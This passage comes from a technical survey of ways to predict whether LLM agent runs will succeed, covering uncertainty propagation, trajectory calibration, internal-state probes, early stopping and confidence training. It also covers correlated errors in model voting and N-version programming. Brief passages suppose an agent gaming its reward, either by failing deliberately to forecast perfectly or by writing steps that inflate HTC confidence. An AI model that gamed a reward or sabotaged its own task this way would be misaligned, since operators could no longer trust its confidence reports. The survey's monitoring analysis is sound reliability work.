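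The gain is also concentrated in one benchmark. Learned weights raised the AUROC by 15 points over equal weights on StrategyQA, a set of 229 yes-or-no questions that require several facts, but by less than 3 points on the other two benchmarks. The published version, *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports an improvement of up to 20%. The largest gain over a final-step measure in the 2024 results was about 19 points, with Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA.

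Because the weights multiply the uncertainties, a step that the model gets wrong with high confidence still has a low weighted uncertainty. A step with an average token probability of 0.999 has an uncertainty of 0.001, and a weight of 10 raises this only to 0.01. Zhao and colleagues' implementation adds a further term for numerical stability, so it may treat such steps somewhat differently.

### UProp and inherited uncertainty

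Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, wanted a method with a firmer basis in information theory and no need for labelled steps. They divide the uncertainty of each decision yₜ into two parts:

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | earlier decisions) + I(yₜ; earlier decisions)

The first part, *intrinsic uncertainty*, is the entropy that remains in the current decision once we know the agent's earlier decisions. The second, *extrinsic uncertainty*, is the mutual information between the current decision and the earlier ones, or how much knowing the earlier decisions helps predict this one. UProp treats extrinsic uncertainty as inherited from the earlier steps.

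This equation is correct for a single step. Duan and colleagues then add both parts over all steps and state that the total is the joint entropy of the run. But by the chain rule, the joint entropy is the sum of the first parts alone. Adding the second parts as well gives the sum of the steps' individual entropies, which is larger than the joint entropy whenever the steps depend on one another.

Suppose an agent picks one of two Fridays at random and uses that date in all five steps. Only two runs are possible, so the joint entropy is 1 bit. The intrinsic uncertainties are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 bits, which correctly add up to 1. The inherited uncertainties are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1 bits, so adding both kinds gives 5 bits. The total would also be 5 bits if the agent picked one of the two Fridays afresh at every step, but in that case the joint entropy would be 5 bits too.

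The combined total therefore counts an early doubt again at every later step that depends on it, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the run. It could still be a useful warning, since a doubtful date that affects five steps deserves attention.

The score that UProp calculates is different again. The software samples ten complete runs and ten alternative decisions at every step. To estimate how much uncertainty a step inherits from an earlier one, it compares the action the agent took at the earlier step with the alternatives, using a simple measure of how much the strings differ. The later decision cancels out of the formula, so the estimate is higher when the earlier samples disagreed, whether or not the disagreement affected later steps.

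As printed, the formula also gives an inherited uncertainty of about 6.9 when all ten samples from an earlier step are identical, although Duan and colleagues explain that such a step should add nothing. The software adds one of these terms for each earlier step, which may be why the researchers found that inherited uncertainty dominates the later steps of a run.

Finally, UProp adjusts for length. Writing IUₜ and EUₜ for the intrinsic and extrinsic parts, the score for one sampled run is

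Σ(IUₜ + EUₜ) / Σ(1 + EUₜ/IUₜ)

Since IUₜ + EUₜ equals IUₜ × (1 + EUₜ/IUₜ), the score is a weighted average of the ordinary step entropies, with weights of 1 + EUₜ/IUₜ. Inherited uncertainty affects only the weights, so more of it can lower the score. Suppose two steps have intrinsic uncertainties of 1.0 and 0.2. If neither inherits anything, the score is 0.6. If the second inherits 1.0, its weight rises from 1 to 6 and the score falls to 0.31.

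The reported gains don't depend on the claim about joint entropy, because AUROC measures only how well a score ranks runs. Duan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. On Linux tasks from AgentBench, UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for average entropy, the best of seven simpler measures. On StrategyQA it averaged 0.628 against 0.593. The simpler measures used the same samples, so extra sampling can't explain the difference. Average entropy did better than UProp in two of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

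Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's average on AgentBench further, to 0.718. But without that part, the printed formula is the same as average entropy, which scored 0.748 as a separate baseline. The two calculations may have used different subsets of the sampled runs, because UProp counts only runs that end in the answer under test. The gain of about 2 points over the average-entropy baseline is the safer estimate of what inheritance contributes.

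Sampling is expensive. An eight-step task requires about 800 generated decisions and ten complete runs, which is impractical if each run buys a ticket.

### RUPA and links between distant steps

SAUP and UProp both treat a run as a chain. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, instead connect each step to the earlier ones it seems to depend on. Their method, RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents), can link a step to seven kinds of things: the step just before it, the latest message from the user or environment, an earlier step that it repeats, one that it continues, one that it replaces with an alternative, a reply that reported an error, and the original task. It finds these links from text similarity and from cue words such as "therefore", "instead" and "timeout".

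The weight of a link is

w = ρ × r × 0.8^(age − 1)

The strength r is fixed for each kind of link, at 0.95 for repetition and 0.35 for the previous step. The factor ρ is larger for kinds of link whose strength varies more across a set of unlabelled runs. Age is the number of steps between the link's two ends.

Suppose the agent repeats a search that failed three steps earlier. The failed search had an uncertainty of 0.9, and the step just before the repeat had 0.1. If we set ρ to 1 for both and ignore the link to the task, the failed search gets a weight of 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.61 and the previous step gets 0.35. The weighted average of the two uncertainties, about 0.61, carries over to the repeated search. A method that used only the previous step would carry over 0.1. RUPA combines 70% of the weighted average with 30% of a fading average of all earlier uncertainty, and adds the uncertainty of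 the step itself. The links reach back only five steps by default, so uncertainty from an older mistake has to pass through the steps in between.

Ma and colleagues compared methods using six open-weight models with roughly 26 to 230 billion parameters on τ²-bench, GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The average AUROC was 0.64 for entropy, 0.66 for UProp, 0.67 for SAUP and 0.71 for RUPA. RUPA was the best method in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest exception was GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where RUPA scored 0.58 and UProp scored 0.72.

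The comparison may be unfair to the older methods. Ma and colleagues found no official code for SAUP or UProp and rebuilt both from the papers. They also used three samples per query for methods that rely on repeated sampling, far fewer than UProp normally uses.

RUPA's score might partly reflect the length of a run. RUPA adds each step's uncertainty to the uncertainty carried over from earlier steps, so under the default settings the score keeps rising even if every step is equally uncertain. But length can't explain the whole result. With MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA's average AUROC was 0.718. It fell to 0.681 when the researchers replaced the graph's links with random ones, which would leave the effect of length largely intact, and to 0.678 without any graph.

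They also used the scores to guide agents. At each step, the agent sampled several actions and took the one with the lowest uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2, this gave Qwen3.5-27B a success rate of 21.3%, compared with 10.5% for random choices, 14.1% for entropy and 15.0% for SAUP.

One of their preliminary tests shows that raw probabilities can mislead. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the token probability of Qwen3.5-27B's output had an AUROC of 0.205, which means that successful runs usually had *lower* probabilities than failed ones. This is far below the 0.5 expected from random scores, though Ma and colleagues describe it as close to random. Reversing the score would have given 0.795. In their main experiment, the same signal from the same model scored 0.547 over the whole benchmark.

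### Uncertain steps that succeed

A reversed result like this is possible because entropy and token probability measure how predictable an agent's behaviour is, not whether it works. Suppose four flights suit the customer equally well and the agent picks one at random. The choice has an entropy of 2 bits, even though any of the four would be right. Grouping samples by meaning doesn't lower this entropy, because the four bookings are different actions. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem, since the uncertainty signal at a step doesn't distinguish an agent that lacks knowledge from one that has several good options.

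The opposite case is more dangerous. An agent that always takes "next Friday" to mean the nearer date has zero entropy at that step, even when the user meant the later one. Ten samples agree, and every token has a high probability. No weighting of the later steps will reveal the mistake unless something in the run contradicts it.

Adding up entropies also doesn't produce a probability. A SAUP score of 0.31 doesn't mean a 31% chance of failure, and a total of 5 bits doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. To turn any of these scores into a probability that a run will succeed, operators need records of which past runs succeeded.

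## Training a predictor of whether an agent's run will succeed

Suppose the operators of the booking agent have records of 500 finished bookings and know which customers got the right ticket. They don't have to choose an aggregation rule in advance, because they can fit one to the records. They describe each run with a few numbers, called features, and fit a logistic regression:

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

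The x's are the features. Fitting means finding the constant b and the weights w that make the recorded outcomes most likely. If the features are the lowest step confidence and the number of steps, fitting might give b = −1 and weights of 4 and −0.1, respectively. The predictor would then give a five-step booking a 62% chance of success if its lowest confidence is 0.5, and an 85% chance if it is 0.8.

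### Forty-eight features of a finished run

In January 2026, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, applied this idea to language-model agents. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), takes the token probabilities from every step of a finished run and computes 48 features:

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Change in confidence from first step to last, largest drop between steps |
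| Position | 14 | Average confidence in the first step and in the last |
| Stability | 10 | How much confidence varies from token to token within a step |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, average number of tokens per step |

HTC feeds these features into a logistic regression. One version keeps all 48 and shrinks their weights. The other uses a lasso penalty, which sets many weights to zero and left between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark. The model is simple because labelled runs are scarce. With 100 to 400 runs from one benchmark, neural networks that took the raw probabilities as input had larger and less stable errors.

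Several features measure length, though their names don't suggest it. HTC's "attention entropy" divides each token's confidence by the total for the step and takes the entropy of the shares, without using the model's attention. For a step of 40 tokens with equal confidence, this is ln 40, or 3.689. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.99, it barely changes, to 3.685. Cutting the step to 20 tokens lowers it to 3.00. Features of this kind, or plain token counts, had the largest weight in at least 15 of 40 fits. Long, rambling steps may well be a sign of trouble, but a new prompt could also change the length of steps.

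The eight benchmarks were SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA (factual questions), MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (hard reasoning), and GAIA. Zhang and colleagues used 500 questions from each, except for GPQA (448) and GAIA (165). Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers against reference solutions and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. The table gives three of the benchmarks, with HTC in its lasso version:

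| Confidence figure | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | HLE ECE | HLE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last-step token probability, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The large improvement in calibration on HLE is weak evidence that HTC's extra features help. The published Brier scores imply that the agent answered about 10% of these questions correctly. Predicting a 10% chance of success for every run would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.09, and HTC's Brier score was 0.090. The rescaled baseline could not match this because it uses temperature scaling, which moves confidence toward or away from 50% and can't turn 80% into 10%. A logistic regression on that single score could have done so, because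 it includes the constant b. HTC's better AUROC on SimpleQA and GPQA is stronger evidence that the extra features help.

### Applying the weights to new tasks

An operator with no labelled runs for a new task might reuse a predictor trained on an earlier task. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting HTC on one benchmark and applying it unchanged to another. They also fitted a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA.

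| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | ECE if fitted on the test benchmark | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

A predictor trained on SimpleQA performed just as well on HotpotQA. One trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as a predictor fitted on HLE itself, but its probabilities were about 50 points too high because the agent did far better on MMLU-Pro. Its weights therefore transferred, and only the constant needs correcting. This takes only an estimate of the new success rate, and 50 labelled runs would give a rate near 10% with a standard error of about 4 points. Moving from SimpleQA to GPQA also made the ranking worse, which changing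 the constant cannot fix.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the general version had the lowest ECE on GAIA. But its Brier score was 0.245, close to the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every run a 50% chance of success. The version fitted on GAIA's own runs scored 0.233.

### Reading the agent's internal state

For each token, a language model builds up a list of thousands of numbers, layer by layer, and converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. These lists, called the model's internal representations, may contain information about the task that is missing from the probabilities.

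*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) tested two ways of predicting a coding agent's success from its internal states. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics* measures how the internal state moves during a run. Its 28 features include the size of each move and the ratio of the net distance to the total path, which is near zero if the state keeps returning to where it started. The *Action Representation Probe* instead averages the internal states at the end of each action, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to them. It leaves out the command that submits the answer, so that the probe can't rely on how a run ends.

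The agents used Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 or 14 billion parameters, or DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion, all small open-weight models that were old by 2026. They had up to ten turns to solve tasks in Bash (200 tasks), SQL (1,014) and Python (971), and programs checked the results, so there was no AI judge. Mammen and colleagues compared their methods with HTC and with a logistic regression on the average token probability. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and language, the results are:

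| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast at the actual success rate | 0.500 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Average token probability | 0.554 | 0.220 | 0.036 |
| HTC | 0.697 | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.697 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.761 | 0.179 | 0.042 |

One of the two internal methods had the best AUROC and Brier score in every combination. On average, though, tracking movement did no better than HTC, so the gain comes from the action probe. The action probe was best in eight combinations and fell behind HTC in the ninth, DeepSeek-Coder on Bash. Average token probability had the lowest ECE in four combinations even though it ranked runs little better than chance, much as a constant forecast would.

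The agents attempted each task only once, so the probe may be detecting hard tasks rather than bad attempts. Many of the SQL questions also share a database. If questions about one database appeared in both the fitting and test data, the probe could have learned which databases are difficult.

### Predictions during the run

HTC can't be used to stop a payment, because its features include the last step and the length of the whole run. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor never gets worse as it sees more of a run, but they did not test HTC on unfinished runs. As tested, the action probe has the same limit, because it averages over all the actions. Mammen and colleagues calculate that reading the probe during a run would take less than 0.05 milliseconds per action, so it would be fast enough, but evidence that it works on unfinished runs is lacking.

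To predict success partway through a run, a predictor has to be trained on partial runs. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate logistic regression to the model's internal state at each of the first six rounds. They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on WebShop and on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. On TextCraft, the predictors for two of the models had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after one round. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the AUROC was 0.59 after one round and 0.90 after three. In the best case, stopping runs that were predicted to fail saved 60% of the generated tokens, with the stopping rule set to keep 90% of the successes. Predictors that used only visible behaviour, such as error messages and token probabilities, saved fewer tokens.

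Visible behaviour is useful because operators can record it for any agent. *EarlyEval* (2026) fits two sets of decision trees to the early parts of past runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. It updates both predictions at every step of a new run and ends the run once the outcome looks clear. This is meant to make testing agents cheaper, and a wrong prediction does less harm in testing than it would with a live customer.

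Early prediction did not work on long searches. *Last Step Matters* had five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, state their confidence at every step of deep-research tasks. At the last step, stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. These signals came from the agents' output, so internal states might still have helped. Ruan and colleagues' tasks were also shorter, which leaves an agent less room to abandon one approach and find another.

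The early successes may also depend on telling hard tasks from easy ones. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that early monitors, including probes of internal states, had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.55 among attempts at the same task.

### Rewarding an agent for good forecasts

A separate predictor leaves the agent as it was. *Outcome-grounded training* instead changes the agent, so that the confidence it states at each step becomes a better forecast of the final result. In October 2026, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. At every step, the agent wrote an action and a run confidence c. Once the run had ended, each step earned a reward of

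1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned into a reward. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average if it states 30%, but only 0.43 if it states 90%.

With this reward alone, an agent could earn more by making sure it fails, because it could then forecast the outcome perfectly. An agent with a 50% chance of success can earn at most 0.75 on average, but it earns 1 if it gives up and states 0%. When the agent trained on its own runs, Hathidara also rewarded success. Adding the chance of success, p, to the best average forecasting reward gives p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p². This total increases with p, so the agent never gains by lowering its chance of success.

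The first experiments were offline. The model continued from points in recorded runs of the untrained agent, and nobody carried out the actions it wrote. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a set of text adventures. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the recorded run had succeeded:

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
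| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Token entropy of the untrained model | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

Training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Among the 10% of steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs was about 4.3 times the average. But on ALFWorld, the untrained model's token entropy predicted success better than the trained confidence did, and step number and output length did even better in two of the environments. Successful runs end early, so step 40 almost always belongs to a failed run. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and length, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance, so training added some information beyond those two measures. The WebShop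 result is the least certain because it is based on only about 20 successes.

In the online experiments, the agent played ALFWorld and learned from its own runs, with six attempts at each task. Hathidara tested four variants of the reward, each in a single training run:

| Measure | Before training | After training, four variants | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% | – |
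| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053 to 0.115 | 0 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137 to 0.157 | 0.161 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 | 0.500 |

Training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, mostly because the agent learned how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed runs last much longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score about as good as the weakest trained variant's.

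The early steps give better evidence of learning. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% led to success before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. A control that rewarded only success and the correct format showed no such gain. The trained agent improved mainly by recognising hard tasks sooner. In a test where the agent always chose the most likely output at each step, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks.

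### The same number of mistakes

On ALFWorld, the trained agent still failed about 80% of the time, even though the reward included success. If a booking agent were trained this way and its success rate did not change, customers would get as many wrong tickets as before unless the operators used its new confidence estimates, for instance by passing doubtful bookings to a person. Operators who saw the calibration error fall could easily think the agent had become safer.

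In TextWorld, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2% during similar training. Because the training rewarded both success and good forecasts, the rise doesn't show that learning to forecast made the agent more capable.

Training a model's confidence can also worsen its behaviour. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) paired moments from successful and failed runs of the same task and trained the robot model OpenVLA to assign higher probabilities to its chosen tokens in the successful runs. On 100 simulated test set-ups, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.74, but the success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three training runs. A drop this small could be chance, but the training could plausibly have caused it, because it altered the same probabilities that select the robot's movements.

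A linear probe on the unmodified model avoids that risk. Godwin's probe had an AUROC of 0.64, and the 95% interval for the trained model's advantage was −0.01 to 0.20. The probes had done better than the trained model on the 50 set-ups he used to choose between versions. For an operator who only wants a warning, the probe looks like the safer first choice.

### Labelled runs and changes after fitting

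Every method here needs finished runs with known outcomes, and good agents produce few failures to learn from. At a 96.5% success rate, 500 runs contain only about 18 failures, too few to estimate 48 weights reliably. Collecting failures from a physical robot may also break equipment. Weak agents produce few successes. Ruan and colleagues calculate that certifying, with 95% confidence, that a stopping rule keeps 99% of successes requires at least 299 successful runs, none of which the rule stopped, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would need about 1,500 runs to produce that many.

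The final outcome is a crude label for a single step. If the booking agent handles nine steps well and then picks the wrong fare, all ten steps are labeled as part of a failure. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead labels steps as on a path to failure only from the first critical error that the agent never corrects. This requires someone to find that error in every failed run.

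A fitted predictor can also go out of date without any visible sign. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between benchmarks with the same model behind the agent, so their results don't show what happens when a provider replaces the model. A replacement could change both the typical token probabilities and the length of the agent's steps. A probe of internal states is even more closely tied to one model, because the same position in another model's list of numbers can mean something else. Ruan and colleagues advise refitting both the probe and its thresholds on new labelled runs after such a change.

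Using the predictor can make those new labels harder to collect. If the operators stop every booking with a confidence below 40%, they never learn how many would have succeeded, and they will have no outcomes for such bookings when they next train the predictor. They could let a small random share of these bookings continue, in a simulator or under human supervision, to collect some of the missing outcomes.

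Zhang and colleagues also suggest using HTC's confidence as a reward for training agents. That could undermine the predictor, because an agent can raise its score by writing steps of the right length with steady token probabilities, whether or not it books the right flight.

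## Combining models or agents that make the same mistakes

Instead of predicting when one agent will fail, operators can give the same question to several models and take the majority answer. Suppose three models each read a customer's request correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a common cause, such as an ambiguous phrase that all three misread. All three are then wrong together on 5% of requests. On the other 95%, each model makes its remaining errors independently, at a rate a that satisfies

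0.05 + 0.95a = 0.10

so a is about 0.053. On these requests, the majority is wrong if two or three models err, which has a probability of

3a²(1 − a) + a³ ≈ 0.008

The total error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. Adding voters can shrink only the 0.008, so the total error rate can't fall below 5%.

| Number of voters | Independent errors | 10% of errors have a common cause | 50% have a common cause |
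|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 99.0% | just under 95% |

When every step of a run has to succeed, the run is more likely to succeed if failures cluster together. Clustering makes a vote less likely to be right, however, because a vote can correct an error only if most of the other voters don't share it.

### The beta factor

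Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that come from common causes the *beta factor*. It is 0.5 in the example above. Suppose a plant needs one working cooling pump and has two, each of which fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in a million attempts. With a beta factor of 0.1, a common cause such as a maintenance error stops both pumps once in 10,000 attempts, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. A third identical pump would barely help, but separate power supplies or maintenance crews might, because they could lower the beta factor.

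The model is crude. It assumes that a common cause disables every component, whereas many real causes affect only some of them.

### Twenty-seven programs

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a vote among the finished programs decides each output. Software engineers hoped that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, with instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random inputs. Any difference from the output of a trusted reference program counted as a failure.

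Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. Programmers at both universities made the same subtle mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in close cases because the arithmetic has limited precision. At most eight programs failed on the same input, so a beta factor that assumes all 27 fail together would not fit these data either.

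Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the experiment's programming process as casual and its testing as inadequate. In their own later experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They added that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. A NASA team that included one of the critics tested for independence in 20 other programs and, like Knight and Leveson, found that the programs did not fail independently.

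Voting still helped a lot, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The *Reply* gives average failure rates of about 700 per million inputs for one program and 40 per million for a vote among three. The published failure counts imply that with independent failures, voting would have brought the rate down to about one per million.

That difference matters most where people want extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at such levels. The target for critical systems in airliners is usually one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years.

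Coding agents have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Using a different language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

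Grouping the programs in threes and having them vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence for N-version programming. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Voting produced no failures in 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios, but 10,296 of those 11,844 contained at least two programs that had never failed on their own, so the majority was always correct.

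### The same wrong answer

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Shared mistakes make voting less reliable, because a wrong answer is more likely to win if the models that err all choose it.

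Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. They found the same for more accurate models, even after controlling for company. As models improve, choosing them from different companies may provide less protection against shared mistakes than it seems to.

Shared errors have consequences beyond voting. When one model grades another, it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been independent.

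A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, but equal weighting may also have contributed, since it lets several weak models overrule a strong one.

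A formula in *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of voting among vision-language models, converts correlation into an effective number of independent votes. If any two of n votes have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the answers of different models had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty such answers were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

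Stronger models can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which of two answers is better. On the benchmark RewardBench, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was 0.07. By the formula, two leading judges count as 1.4 independent votes, and a mixed pair counts as 1.9. But mixed panels did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

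### When every model is wrong

As with the steps of a run, figures for pairs of models don't determine how well the whole group will do. Suppose again that three models are each wrong on 10% of requests, and that any two of them are both wrong on 5%. All three might fail on the same 5%, and each might fail alone on a further 5%, in which case the majority is right 95% of the time. Or each pair might fail on a different 5% while the third model is right, in which case the majority is right only 85% of the time. That is worse than any single model, even though at least one model is right on every request.

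Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often all the models get the same problem wrong. This rate limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of the models' answers, since it can't select a right answer that no model gave. Chen tested 67 models, ranging from GPT-5.5 to small open-weight ones, on mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the rate is uncertain (the 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%), and a few of the 17 might be due to errors in the answer key.

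Multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look more capable than it is, because in a large pool some model will usually pick the right option by luck. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions, every model tested got the same 10 wrong.

Even when some model has the right answer, operators still have to identify that model. Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question, and none gained much over always using the best model. Combining different models helped a little if they were similarly accurate. Three such models beat three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

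### A million steps without an error

Sampling one model repeatedly can remove occasional slips but not a mistake the model makes every time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

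Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate task. For each one, a new call gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The call includes none of the earlier conversation, so a long history can't degrade the answer. The software keeps sampling answers for each move until one has k more votes than any other.

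Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every vote. The wrong answer now wins. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This holds for every sequence, so these are also the odds that the right answer wins. As a probability, that is

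1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a run of s steps, raise this to the power s. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of a flawless 20-disk solution:

| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed (k) | Chance of a flawless run | Chance with a lead one vote smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 97.6% | 80% |
| 99% | 4 | 98.9% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 35% |

At 99% accuracy, each extra vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same overall risk of an error. The lead therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, with a required lead of three votes (k = 3), and got every move right.

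Splitting the task into single moves is essential. If each call made a block of 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, it would get the whole block right only about once in 23,000 tries. The paper's formulas imply that voting on such blocks would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

The method also relies on conditions that most agents don't have. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and each position had one correct next move, so the software could compare answers exactly. A booking agent has to work out the steps itself, and several flights may be equally good. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and they use the puzzle to test how reliably a model follows instructions.

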